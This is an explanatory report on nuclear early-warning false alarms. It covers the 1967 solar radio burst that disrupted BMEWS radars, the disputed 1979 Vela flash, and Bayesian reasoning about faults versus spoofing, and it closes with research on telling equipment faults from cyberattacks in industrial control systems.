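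The physics supports them. A radar detects faint echoes at its own frequency, which for BMEWS was 440 MHz, and strong radio noise at that frequency masks them. Nobody measured the sun at 440 MHz that day, but the Massachusetts observatory recorded 373,000 solar flux units at 606 MHz, the highest reading to that date, and an instrument at 184 MHz went off the scale. For comparison, about 1,000 units can begin to interfere with a mobile-phone mast facing the sun. Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the burst was also extreme at the radars' frequency. The sun was low in the northern sky, in view of all three sites, and the Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it.

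All three radars worked in the same way and faced the same sun, so the sun could disrupt them all at once. Simultaneous trouble at three distant sites might therefore have looked like a coordinated operation, even though it was little help in determining whether an enemy was involved. Telling solar interference from hostile action required data from outside the radar network.

The solar cause is well supported, but how close the bombers came to taking off is less certain. Air Force documents from the early 1980s refer to a "near incident" without describing it. The evidence that jamming was suspected comes from the memories of people who were there or analysed the event afterwards, and from memorial tributes to the colonel who ran the forecasting office. Some of these people had worked in that office and may have overestimated its part. Knipp and colleagues give the times of the solar bursts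 to the minute but no times for the radar trouble, so readers cannot check how closely the two matched.

Solar noise can also create false targets. On 15 July 2002, Air Force forecasters saw a large flare and issued a warning. A NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that interference had made it register incoming objects that were not there. An operator without the solar data could have taken this for an attack or spoofing.

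### The double flash of September 1979

Vela 6911, the satellite that recorded the flash, belonged to a fleet that the United States had launched to detect nuclear explosions above ground, which a 1963 treaty prohibited. It was not part of the missile-warning system, and nobody had to decide within minutes whether to respond. The case therefore shows how much experts can determine when they have months to work and most of the government's data.

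At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, the satellite was about 110,000 kilometres above the South Atlantic when both of its optical sensors, called bhangmeters, recorded a double flash. A bhangmeter uses a light-sensitive diode to record how the brightness of a scene changes over time, starting when the light is both bright enough and rising fast enough. The two sensors, YCA and YVA, sat about 30 centimetres apart, and YCA was more sensitive than YVA.

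A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as its outer surface, a shock front, cools and blocks the light from inside. As the shock front expands further, it becomes transparent and the hotter interior shines through. The second pulse lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. The timing also indicates the size of the explosion. In this case, the light reached its minimum after 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53, which fits a small explosion of one or two kilotons.

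At first most experts thought the Vela event of 22 September 1979 was a nuclear test. In *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, Burr and Cohen (2016) published the findings of a CIA-sponsored panel, which judged the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere". One of its three members was the physicist Richard Garwin, who had worked on the design of the hydrogen bomb. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) recalls saying that it was too soon to tell but that he would bet two to one on a test.

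No other satellite confirmed the flash. Two other working Velas detected nothing, nor did two of the infrared missile-warning satellites, which also carried bhangmeters and could see part of the same area. They could have missed an explosion that was outside their view or under thick cloud. Vela 6911 carried another sensor for locating explosions, but the flash was too faint to trigger it, so the flash could have come from anywhere in an area several thousand kilometres across.

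### Why the Ruina panel doubted a test

In October 1979, President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to evaluate the signal. Under their terms of reference, *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, they were to consider a natural cause, including a coincidence of several natural events, and put numerical limits on its probability. They were also to look for a technical malfunction, such as interference from other equipment on the satellite, and review any data that might corroborate an explosion.

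By 9 November the panel had doubts. That day's *Evening Report* (1979) from the White House science office noted that some earlier non-nuclear signals resembled nuclear ones in key respects. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred unexplained flashes, which analysts called the "zoo".

The panel's main argument came from comparing the two sensors. Suppose YCA reads 20 when YVA reads 10. If both are detecting the same distant light, YVA should read 10 again whenever YCA returns to 20, even if the ratio differs at other levels of brightness. Plotting one sensor's readings against the other's should therefore produce a single narrow track. The panel made this plot for twelve confirmed explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded and for the September flash. The first pulse of the September flash followed the same track as the explosions, but the second departed from it.

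A light source close to the satellite could explain this. A speck a few metres away appears at a different angle to each of two sensors 30 centimetres apart, while something on Earth looks the same to both. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. A few fast particles would have caused the first pulse, and a slower cloud would have caused the second.

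In *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, Press (1980) sent the final report to the head of the CIA and gave three reasons for concluding that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion: the mismatch, the earlier non-nuclear signals and the lack of persuasive corroborating evidence. The panel had been asked for a probability but stated that it could not compute one.

### Was the satellite itself at fault?

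Wright and De Geer, an Australian and a Swedish scientist, make the most detailed challenge to this reasoning in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017). Using technical reports that had since become public, they argue that the mismatch probably came from the ageing satellite and its more sensitive sensor.

The sensors' electronics cancelled out sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered a recording. Because the satellite turned once every 64 seconds, the background light then drifted up or down, and the recorded signal included this drift. It appeared in every nuclear explosion the Velas recorded, usually starting about 100 milliseconds after the trigger. The panel knew about the drift and had cut off its twelve comparison tracks where it began.

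That comparison assumes the drift always started late, but tests after the September flash showed that on Vela 6911 it could begin after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case after only 2. If it began that early on 22 September, it would have distorted most or all of the second pulse. The drift was also usually larger in YCA than in YVA.

Engineers could not compare the flash with a recent explosion seen by the same pair of sensors. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault made the satellite lose the second half of each recording, everything after about 30 milliseconds. The only confirmed explosion it detected after the fault cleared and before the flash was too weak to trigger YVA. Vela 6911 had therefore gone seven years without a complete recording of an explosion by both sensors. Laser tests showed that the sensors were working normally, but the laser gave a single pulse of about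 a millisecond, so the tests could not show how the sensors would respond to a long second pulse. The panel's report did not mention the memory fault.

The tests show that early drift was possible, but not that it occurred on the night of the flash. This explanation relies on a kind of fault that engineers observed on this satellite, whereas nobody has produced a working model of the debris cloud.

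The shape of the satellite also counts against the debris explanation. Solar panels covered 24 of its 26 sides, and only six of those sides bordered the face with the sensors. When a fast particle hits a brittle material such as a solar panel, most of the debris flies off at right angles to the surface, which would have taken it away from the sensors' view. But Wright and De Geer had no engineering drawings and estimated the angles from photographs and artists' impressions.

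In a 1980 study, a contractor tried to explain the flash with a single piece of debris. The best candidate was a rounded fragment about a millimetre across, with one tiny flat face, drifting past at a metre per second and rotating slowly about two axes. Its surface also needed a smudge or a bright patch in the right place. The contractor considered this conceivable but extremely improbable.

One of Wright and De Geer's arguments is weaker than they claim. Of 83 zoo events recorded over 22.8 years of sensor operation, they found 39 that were about as faint as the September flash or fainter, and 3 that lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the chance of a zoo event having both is 39/83 × 3/83, or about 0.017. That is about once in 59 events, or once in 16 years of sensor operation, rather than the once in 5,000 that they conclude. Faintness and duration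 therefore do little to distinguish the flash from zoo events.

The signal's shape is much stronger evidence. In the published data, no zoo event produced the classic double flash on both sensors with the right timing and brightness. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), a State Department official said that the Velas had seen this signature 41 times before, and that it had undoubtedly been a nuclear test every time. But Richard Muller, a member of the Ruina panel, remembers learning that double pulses were common. The panel's report mentioned only a few among several hundred unexplained signals, but outsiders cannot check the shapes because most of the recordings remain unpublished.

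The nuclear explanation also has a difficulty, because the first pulse rose more slowly than that of a French test in 1974. Weapons scientists found that a large mass around the bomb, such as a barge, could delay the first peak, and a model with 8,000 kilograms around a two-kiloton device came close to the YVA recording. But they had no data from real low-yield tests to check this against, and in another model, 100 tons of surrounding seawater removed the first pulse.

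Both explanations therefore require something unusual. The panel's requires a very particular cloud of debris in front of two working sensors. Wright and De Geer's requires a real explosion and a malfunction that distorted one sensor's reading, making a true signal look false.

### Iodine and underwater sound

Independent evidence should have been able to settle the matter. But the Air Force took several days to send aircraft to collect fallout, according to *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's report on a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists. John Deutch, then under secretary of energy, called this handling "chillingly bad."

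Sheep from south-eastern Australia contained iodine-131, a possible trace of fallout, in October and November 1979. A nuclear explosion produces iodine-131, which can settle on grass and collect in the thyroid glands of grazing animals. Its half-life is about eight days, so less than 1% remains after eight weeks, and any found in a fresh sample must have a recent source. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, the second part of a study by De Geer and Wright (2018), concludes that the iodine-131 would fit sheep grazing under fallout from a small nuclear test in the southern Indian Ocean.

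The Ruina panel had dismissed this evidence. One member, Wolfgang Panofsky, visited the laboratory and reported that its detector had no shielding and reacted to packages carried by passers-by. De Geer and Wright reply that he saw a different instrument and that four inches of lead surrounded the thyroid detector. They cite its low background count of about 0.3 per second, thousands of times below what an unshielded detector of that kind would register. The scientist who made the measurements also repeated them in August 1980 to confirm that no long-lived source was producing a signal at the same energies. These points answer the criticism of the detector well, but iodine in sheep cannot show where or exactly when an explosion took place.

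The Naval Research Laboratory searched recordings from the Navy's hydrophones, or underwater microphones, and on 30 June 1980 sent the White House a 300-page report, still classified at the time of the 2019 conference. De Geer and Wright reconstructed some of its findings from a letter by Alan Berman, the laboratory's director. All three hydrophones picked up a similar signal lasting 8 to 32 seconds, more than 150 times as powerful as the background in one frequency band. Sound takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres through seawater, so if the flash marked the moment of the explosion, the arrival times would indicate how far away the explosion was. Berman placed it near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica.

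The panel finished its main report before the NRL completed this one. Garwin wrote in 2019 that he wished the panel had had access to it, because the timing of sound can be decisive. He still wanted to see the details, though, and gave the example of a committee he had served on, which re-examined a police recording supposed to contain the shots that killed President Kennedy. The committee's analysis of the sound showed that the recording did not contain them.

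Muller says Berman's team did brief the panel in December 1980 and that a supplementary report then dealt with the acoustic evidence. That report was also classified, and historians had not found a copy by 2020. Outsiders therefore could not read either of the two documents containing the technical argument that might have settled the case.

Some of the other supporting evidence was poor. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had detected a disturbance travelling through the upper atmosphere from roughly the right direction, which had about a 1 in 50 chance of occurring at random. Even the NRL rejected a connection. Garwin recalls taking the scientist who presented this evidence aside to explain that he had misinterpreted the timing. Garwin also thought that a Defense Intelligence Agency official was counting any unusual data as support for an explosion.

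### Forty years without agreement

The people involved still disagree, even about how the panel saw its task. Martin (1980) recorded in *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* that Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the State Department in June 1980 that political considerations had made the panel's report a whitewash. Garwin and Muller strongly deny any political pressure. Jerry Mullins, a weapons-laboratory analyst, remembers Ruina describing his job to him in 1985 as seeing whether there was any non-nuclear explanation. Muller called the remark glib and said it did not represent the committee.

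If Ruina did see his job that way, his view was narrower than the terms of reference, which also required assessing how probable the alternatives were. Finding a possible alternative is much easier than showing that it is likely.

One panel member, quoted in 1980, said the panel initially put the odds at four to one in favour of a test and ended at four to one against. Cohen and Burr report that Muller now puts the chance of a test as close to zero as possible, while the CIA once put it above 90%. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon at sea near South Africa. Two weapons-laboratory analysts at the 2019 conference preferred the verdict "not proven".

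The published evidence now makes a small nuclear test the more likely explanation, mainly because Wright and De Geer have plausibly explained why the sensor readings differed. But that judgement depends heavily on these two researchers, and the acoustic data could still overturn it.

If it was a test, Israel is most often suspected of conducting it, perhaps with South African help. Neither government has acknowledged a test. Former US officials, including the head of the National Security Agency at the time, deny that anyone intercepted a message proving who was responsible.

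### Why a successful deception might not appear in the record

Nobody demonstrated deliberate deception in any of these cases. This is weak evidence that spoofing is rare, because a successful spoof would probably not be recorded as one. A spoof that hid a launch or replayed quiet data as live might raise no alarm to investigate. If a spoof caused a false alarm that officers dismissed, it could leave strange data that engineers could not reproduce, as an intermittent fault does. Investigators in 1980 likewise could not make the suspect chip fail again under test, though the published documents give no reason to suspect an intruder.

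Secrecy adds to the problem. A government that discovered a spoof would have good reasons to keep quiet, since the attacker would learn from an announcement that the method had worked, and other countries would learn where the system was weak. The attacker might want to use the method again. The Navy's report on the 1979 flash was still secret forty years later, and no detailed public account of the 1967 solar storm appeared for 49 years, though that case involved no enemy deception.

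Faults and natural interference can also be wrongly blamed on an enemy. Without the solar forecasters, the interference of May 1967 might have been recorded as Soviet jamming. A government embarrassed by its own error may prefer to blame an enemy. No one outside the governments concerned can tell how many cases of hidden spoofing or wrongly blamed faults there are, so the public record could understate or overstate deliberate interference.

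## What can operators conclude when warning indicators disagree?

Warning data pass through ground stations, computers and communication lines on their way from the sensor to the screen, and any of these can corrupt the data. Disagreement between indicators helps officers find out which one did. If the data look normal when they leave a satellite's ground station but show missiles after a computer in Colorado has processed them, the error entered somewhere between those two points. Watch officers can roughly locate the error by telephone in a few minutes, while engineers can take weeks to trace it to a single part.

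### Finding where the error entered

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes NORAD's routine in the early 1980s. When an indication of a launch appeared, the missile warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain asked the sensor sites whether they had it too. Other offices checked whether the object was one of more than 4,000 already in space, whether the sun was active, and whether intelligence knew of a planned test. If the sites had nothing on their displays, the staff looked for a fault in the network or at NORAD. If the sites had the same indication, NORAD's commander treated it as a threat.

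When a site confirms an indication, operators can rule out a fault further along the line, but not a natural trigger. In October 1979 the crew at Mount Hebo could have truthfully confirmed that their radar was tracking something, because it was following a falling rocket body. Marsh overlooks this when she writes that the site had no sign of a launch in any of the six threat assessment conferences of 1978 to 1980. The radar itself raised the October alarm, and real missiles were in flight in March 1980.

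Comparing raw sensor data with processed data is the best way to catch a computer error. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, regional commands can receive data directly from satellites and process it locally, while stations in the United States also process it. If the two results differ, one of the processing chains is at fault. If they match, the processing is probably sound, but a bright cloud or a spoofed satellite signal would appear in both.

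Operators can also narrow down the source of an error by comparing displays at different command posts. Different numbers at different posts, as in June 1980, point to the outgoing messages. The same attack on several screens but not in the sensor data, as in November 1979, points to the central computers. Neither pattern shows whether the error was deliberate. In June 1980, an intruder who altered outgoing messages at random would have produced much the same displays as the suspect chip.

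Officers can also check whether the reported events fit the physics of missile flight. According to Marsh, the satellite system flags a possible launch within 30 seconds and gives a launch point and direction about a minute and a half later. A radar should find the missile three to seven minutes after the computers label it a threat. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometres a second by the end of its boost, so a track that jumps much more than 420 kilometres in a minute is not a missile. The launch point calculated from the radar track should also be close to where the satellite detected the plume.

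The displays of 3 June 1980 failed these checks badly, since they included missiles that had supposedly landed without anyone reporting an explosion.

However, some disagreement is normal even in a real attack. Marsh notes that a satellite and a radar may place the same launch in different spots, so that the system displays two launches, and that debris can make four or five missiles look like thirty. A rule requiring perfect agreement would therefore reject real attacks.

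| What officers find | Explanations that survive | What an attack would also require |
|---|---|---|
| All posts show the same attack; direct sensor feeds show nothing | Test data, another malfunction or spoofing in the central computers | Blinded or spoofed sensors |
| Posts show different numbers; direct feeds show nothing | Malfunction or spoofing in outgoing messages, links or displays | Blinded or spoofed sensors, with bad data on top |
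| A satellite reports a plume; radar finds nothing when a missile should be in view | Natural trigger, satellite malfunction, spoofed satellite data, a real launch aimed elsewhere | A broken, jammed or spoofed radar |
| Radar reports a track; no satellite reported a plume | Falling space debris, solar noise, radar malfunction, spoofed radar data | A plume that the satellites missed or an enemy hid |
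| Satellite and radar agree, and the times and places fit | Attack, a real test launch, realistic test data, spoofing | Nothing more |
| A sensor or link goes dead | Malfunction, solar interference, jamming, sabotage | Nothing more |

### When two sources are really one

Agreement between two reports can only rule out errors that arise before the reports pass through a shared component. Suppose, using invented figures, that a satellite feed and a radar feed each produce a false missile once in 1,000 checks. If they fail independently, both will show a false missile once in a million checks. If both feeds then pass through a computer that puts a false missile into both once in 10,000 checks, they will agree on a false missile about a hundred times as often, even though neither sensor has become less reliable.

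Two sources can share more than computers. In May 1967, the sun affected all three radar sites, although they stood thousands of kilometres apart. Two stations might also run the same faulty software. A telephone call to another officer may add nothing if both officers' displays draw on the same source.

A deliberate attacker makes this problem worse because an attacker can seek out the shared computer, whereas a random fault is no more likely to strike it than any other computer of the same quality. A single break-in there would supply both the warning and its confirmation, so dual phenomenology gives no protection against it.

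Spoofing the two sensors separately would be harder, because the attacker would have to create a false plume and then, minutes later, a false radar track with a matching launch point, speed and direction. However, NORAD's own simulation software produced a convincing false attack in 1979.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Even after officers locate an error, several explanations may remain, and they have to judge how likely each one is. That depends partly on the base rate, which is how often each kind of event happens, regardless of the particular warning. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or about 0.27 a day. Another 3,703 conferences were routine, and there was no attack.

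Bayes' rule combines the base rate of each possible cause with new evidence. It multiplies how often a cause occurs by the chance that the cause would produce that evidence. Dividing this product by the sum of the products for all possible causes gives the probability of that cause given the evidence.

Suppose a first sensor reports missiles during a crisis. Only the 0.27 below comes from records, and the other inputs are invented. The assumed attack rate of 0.01 a day is very high, since it gives a 26% chance of attack over a 30-day crisis.

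| Cause of the first warning | Warnings a day | Chance that a second sensor confirms | Confirmed warnings a day | Share of confirmed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault or natural trigger | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.00027 | 2% |
| Spoofing | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 34% |
| Attack | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 64% |

Before the second sensor reports, attacks account for 0.01 of 0.29 warnings a day, or 3.4%. If the second sensor confirms the warning, that share rises to 64%. An officer who never considered spoofing would leave out the middle row and calculate 97%.

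In calm times, an attack is far less likely before any warning data arrive. Suppose attack and spoofing each now occur at a rate of 0.00001 a day, or about once in 270 years, and everything else stays the same.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in a crisis | Chance of attack in calm times |
|---|---|---|
| First warning only | 3.4% | 0.004% |
| Second sensor confirms | 64% | 3.3% |
| Second sensor confirms, spoofing left out | 97% | 3.4% |
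| Second sensor silent | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| Second sensor silent, and an attacker could silence it in half of all attacks | 1.8% | 0.002% |

In calm times, even a confirmed warning is probably false. Faults and natural triggers rarely set off both sensors, but they are so much more common than attacks that they still make up 95% of confirmed warnings. Spoofing therefore hardly affects the result.

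That result depends heavily on the assumed 0.001 chance of false confirmation, which implies that a fault or natural trigger would cause a false warning on both sensors about once in ten years. As a rough check, Marsh's figures from NORAD list 999 conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983, of which six led to threat assessment conferences and none to a missile attack conference. If none of the 999 was a false confirmation, the true chance could be anywhere from zero to about 0.003. At 0.0001, a confirmed warning in calm times would be an attack 23% of the time instead of 3.3%. A shared computer would make false confirmation more likely. If it raised the chance to 0.05, a confirmed warning in a crisis would be an attack only 34% of the time.

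The measured rate of 0.27 is less reliable than it looks, too. The conferences included real Soviet launches. A second sensor would correctly confirm these, so officers have to use the impact points to rule out an attack. The yearly number of conferences also rose to 255 in 1983, or 0.7 a day. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new criteria for calling a conference.

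### Why a second sensor does less against a deceiver

In the crisis example, a real attack is 950 times as likely as a fault or natural trigger to produce confirmation (0.95 against 0.001), but only 1.9 times as likely as spoofing (0.95 against 0.5). Agreement between sensors is therefore strong evidence against a fault or natural trigger, but much weaker evidence against spoofing by a capable adversary.

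The probability of attack depends largely on the deceiver's skill. If the deceiver had only a one-in-twenty chance of faking the second sensor, confirmation from that sensor would put the probability at 93%. Confirmation from a third sensor would help if the deceiver had to defeat it separately. If the deceiver had an even chance of faking that one too, the probability of attack would rise from 64% to 78%. The third sensor would add almost nothing if all three reported through a computer that the deceiver already controlled.

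Requiring sensors to agree also makes real attacks easier to miss. If each sensor independently detects 95% of missiles, two will both detect 90% and three will all detect 86%. Accepting a report from either of two sensors would catch 99.75%, but it would also let through the false alarms of both. Planners knew about this trade-off early on. Turner (1969) calculated warning probabilities and false-warning rates for combinations of several systems in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*.

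In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, then at the US National Defense University, argue that the satellite system for detecting nuclear explosions may require too many sensors to agree before it issues a report. Insiders call the result "the silent sensor syndrome". An enemy could hide an attack by silencing one sensor if a system requires two to agree, or raise a false alarm by faking one sensor's signal if the system accepts either alone.

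A silent radar is good evidence against an attack only if it is working and scanning the right piece of sky. If it has failed, the failure may be part of the attack. RAND, an American research organisation, imagines a case in which Russian operators lose communications while evaluating a satellite alarm and ask whether sabotage is the cause. Officers therefore need to know that the second sensor was working, for example from a test signal, before they treat its silence as evidence against an attack.

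*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD considered treating an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, because it feared saboteurs and jamming. Under such a rule, the solar storm of May 1967 would have counted as evidence of a Soviet strike if it had come during a crisis.

Blair also wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would probably be positive already, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough for high confidence. In the worked example, that combination, a single unconfirmed warning in a crisis, gives only a 3.4% chance of attack. A confirmed warning in calm times gives 3.3%, though the two figures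 are close only because of the calm-time rates chosen. A warning from both sensors in a crisis raises the chance to 64% but still leaves a one-in-three chance of deception, which matters a great deal if the response is irreversible.

### Odd-looking data and the masked attack

In June 1980 the officers treated illogical numbers as a reason to reject the warning. They were right, and doing so is sensible as long as an enemy cannot influence how the data look. Suppose that nine in ten malfunctions produce illogical data, and that only one in twenty attacks does. If we ignore spoofing, illogical data would then cut the chance of attack after a first warning in the crisis example from 3.6% to 0.2%.

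An attacker who knew that operators find odd-looking data reassuring could send such data before attacking. If half of all attacks began that way, seeing it would lower the chance of attack only to 2%, and operators would lose most of the reassurance it gives them.

Hart and Goldwater raised the possibility of a real attack masked in this way, and noted that "an air of confusion" had followed the June 1980 decision that the data were false. They also doubted whether anyone could write checklists for every scenario, or whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using judgement.

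On 3 June the false numbers travelled only on the line from NORAD. The system's layout suggests that if Soviet submarines had fired a few minutes later, the satellites and Pave Paws could still have reported the missiles directly to all four command posts. If the attack had come from intercontinental missiles, SAC would have received the satellite warning directly, but the BMEWS confirmation would have come down the line that SAC's officers had just learned to ignore. NORAD's own displays were working, so its staff could have passed on the radar reports by telephone, but SAC might not have believed them quickly enough.

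Officers can partly avoid this trap by asking separately whether the display is reliable and whether missiles are in the air. Nonsense on one display means that the display, or something feeding it, is unreliable, but it is very little evidence about whether an attack is under way. Officers have to judge that from other sources. If the sensors had also been down in June 1980, the strange numbers alone would have been a poor reason to relax.

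Nuño and Standley give the best-known example of officers explaining away a real warning. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates in Hawaii detected more than 50 aircraft on their radar, 137 miles out. One of them tested the equipment and found no fault. When he reported the contact, headquarters told him the planes were friendly bombers. Within minutes, according to War on the Rocks, 353 Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. The test had correctly ruled out a malfunction, but nobody checked headquarters' explanation.

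The paper raises the concern that an enemy could encourage such mistakes by secretly causing repeated false alarms, or by persuading operators that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite. It cites no case of either.

### How often would false alarms overlap?

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often false alarms would coincide or last long enough to cause a war. Their answers differ enormously, mainly because they count different events.

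Marsh asked how often false alarms on two kinds of sensor would overlap. She treated the six threat assessment conferences in six years as false alarms, or one a year, and assumed that they followed a Poisson process, occurring independently at a constant average rate. For intercontinental missiles, the second alarm had to begin within 27 minutes of the first to leave three minutes of overlap for a launch order. The chance that the next alarm comes that soon is about 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051. At one alarm a year, such an overlap would occur once every 19,467 years on average.

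She considered this a lower limit, because it counted two alarms on the same kind of sensor as an overlap, and because real confirmation would also require matching launch and impact points. For submarine missiles, the window was nine minutes and the wait was 58,400 years. These missiles are the more dangerous threat, and they look safer only because alarms are less likely to overlap by chance in a shorter window. Officers would also have less time to resolve an overlap.

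How safe the system appears depends heavily on which events count as alarms, because the alarm rate enters the calculation twice. The 147 display conferences amount to 98 a year. Using 98 alarms a year instead of one shortens the wait by a factor of almost ten thousand, to about two years. This estimate is far too pessimistic, since most of these alarms ended quickly and few would have matched.

The assumption that alarms are independent is a bigger problem. Three of the alarms in 1980 came within ten days, probably from the same equipment. Alarms from a recurring fault do not follow a Poisson process, and a shared fault can affect two lines at once. Marsh also left out sabotage and human error, and acknowledged that including sabotage would shorten the wait.

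In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to reach a much more alarming estimate, that any long crisis had about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike. They assumed a policy of "launch on warning", under which a country might fire before a second kind of sensor had confirmed the attack. A single alarm could then trigger a strike if officers failed to resolve it in time.

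Resolution times can explain such a high figure. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives a central estimate of 3.5 minutes for a display conference to resolve an alarm. Under launch on warning, its central estimates for the time the United States has to decide are 20.25 minutes for intercontinental missiles and 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time is e^(−decision time / average resolution time), which is 0.3% for intercontinental missiles and 40% for submarine missiles.

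At 0.27 alarms a day, a 30-day crisis would produce about eight. The chance that at least one outlasted the decision time would be 2.5% if all eight looked like intercontinental missiles and 96% if all eight looked like submarine missiles. A mixture could easily produce the 50% that Wallace and colleagues found. The times used here come largely from their own work, so this is not an independent check, but it does show that short flight times matter more in such models than the number of alarms.

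Marsh objected that earlier work of this kind by Sennott and Crissey had counted every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, which NORAD did not do. She also complained that writers on the subject had largely ignored the human decisions between an alarm and a launch. Her second objection is fair, because an alarm that nobody has explained in twenty minutes does not by itself cause a launch. Her own estimate avoids the problem only by requiring both kinds of sensor to agree.

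Barrett and colleagues tried to model the whole path from false alarm to launch with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an outcome down into combinations of events that could lead to it. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing inputs from wide ranges. The median annual chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm was 0.9%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that a mistaken launch was possible only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

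### How far can anyone trust such numbers?

Some of the inputs rest on almost no data. To estimate whether a leader would launch after a false alarm had reached the highest level, Barrett and colleagues had one historical case for calm times, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, and none for a crisis. From this, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three in calm times and one in two in a crisis. These figures reflect the lack of data and are not findings about how leaders behave.

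The alarm rates are also old, covering 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has not released comparable figures since the mid-1980s. The historical record is only a weak test of the results. After 37 years without a nuclear war caused by a false alarm, Barrett and colleagues could reject only models that put the annual chance of such a war above 8%.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman still defends the method, which engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. It can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened from the steps that would lead to it, and it may reveal overlooked paths. He accepts that applying it to nuclear deterrence poses "significant challenges". In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett extend the approach to 14 ways a nuclear war might start, including several kinds of false alarm.

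Deliberate deception is hardest for the method to handle, because an enemy chooses when to act. Barrett and colleagues included one deliberate cause, a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for a strike by the other. They found it much less likely than ordinary false alarms to produce a warning at the highest level. But they assumed that terrorists would strike at random times, and acknowledged that real ones might wait for a crisis. A government that wanted to spoof a warning system might also wait for one.

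The paper recommends paying more attention to ranges and trends than to single results, which seems right for the worked example too. The example's exact percentages are of little use, but it shows which inputs matter. With no spoofing, a confirmed warning in the crisis would be an attack 97% of the time. That falls to 64% at 0.01 spoofs a day and 27% at 0.05. Operators can't tell from records of past alarms which spoofing rate is closest to the real one, because those records may not show successful spoofs.

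## Can engineering tests tell a fault from a deliberate attack?

When a reading looks wrong at a nuclear power plant or waterworks, the staff have to work out whether a part has failed or someone has interfered, much as staff at a warning centre do. Engineers have published a good deal of research on this problem, but none of the studies below tested a missile-warning system, so they don't show how well any test would work at NORAD. They do show what kinds of test are possible and how those tests can fail.

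NIST, the US standards agency, published a simple example in 2016. An operator opens the valve that fills a tank, but the reported water level does not rise. The controller, the valve or the level sensor may have broken, or an intruder may have caused the anomaly.

Researchers in this field call deliberate interference a cyberattack. The kind closest to spoofing is "false data injection", in which an intruder sends the operators false readings. In a replay attack, the false readings are old recordings passed off as live data. Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) wrote that distinguishing a replay attack from a biased sensor, which reads too high or too low by a fixed amount, was an open problem. They noted that fault isolation methods mainly locate a fault, usually without regard to whether someone caused it.

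### Reading the plant and its network together

A broken sensor and a hacked one may give the same reading, but a hacker often leaves traces in the plant's network traffic. Vaddi, Pietrykowski and colleagues used both sensor readings and network traffic in their 2020 paper, *Dynamic bayesian networks based abnormal event classifier for nuclear power plants*.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Here the causes are conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as a failed valve or an intruder in the controller, and the effects are what instruments record, such as water levels and network traffic. Tables give the chance of each observation under each condition. As new data arrive, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every condition, then carries the result forward to the next time step. A wrong water level makes a fault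 more likely if network traffic is normal, but a cyberattack more likely if the reading comes just after a burst of strange commands.

The team connected a two-tank water system and an industrial controller to a nuclear plant simulator. They designed 27 cyberattacks and 14 faults, and used six of the cyberattacks and two of the faults to adjust the tables by hand. The classifier then correctly labelled each of the 33 remaining events as a fault or a cyberattack, and located 32 of them.

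This is a good result, but the sample was small. Only 12 of the 33 events were faults, and a classifier that misclassified one fault in five as a cyberattack would still get all 12 right about 7% of the time. The same team also designed both the events and the classifier. Li, Sundaram and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Monitoring for Detection of Adversarial Subtle Process Variations*, add that the method is only as credible as its input probabilities. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often a valve sticks, but they have no such records for estimating how often intruders attack.

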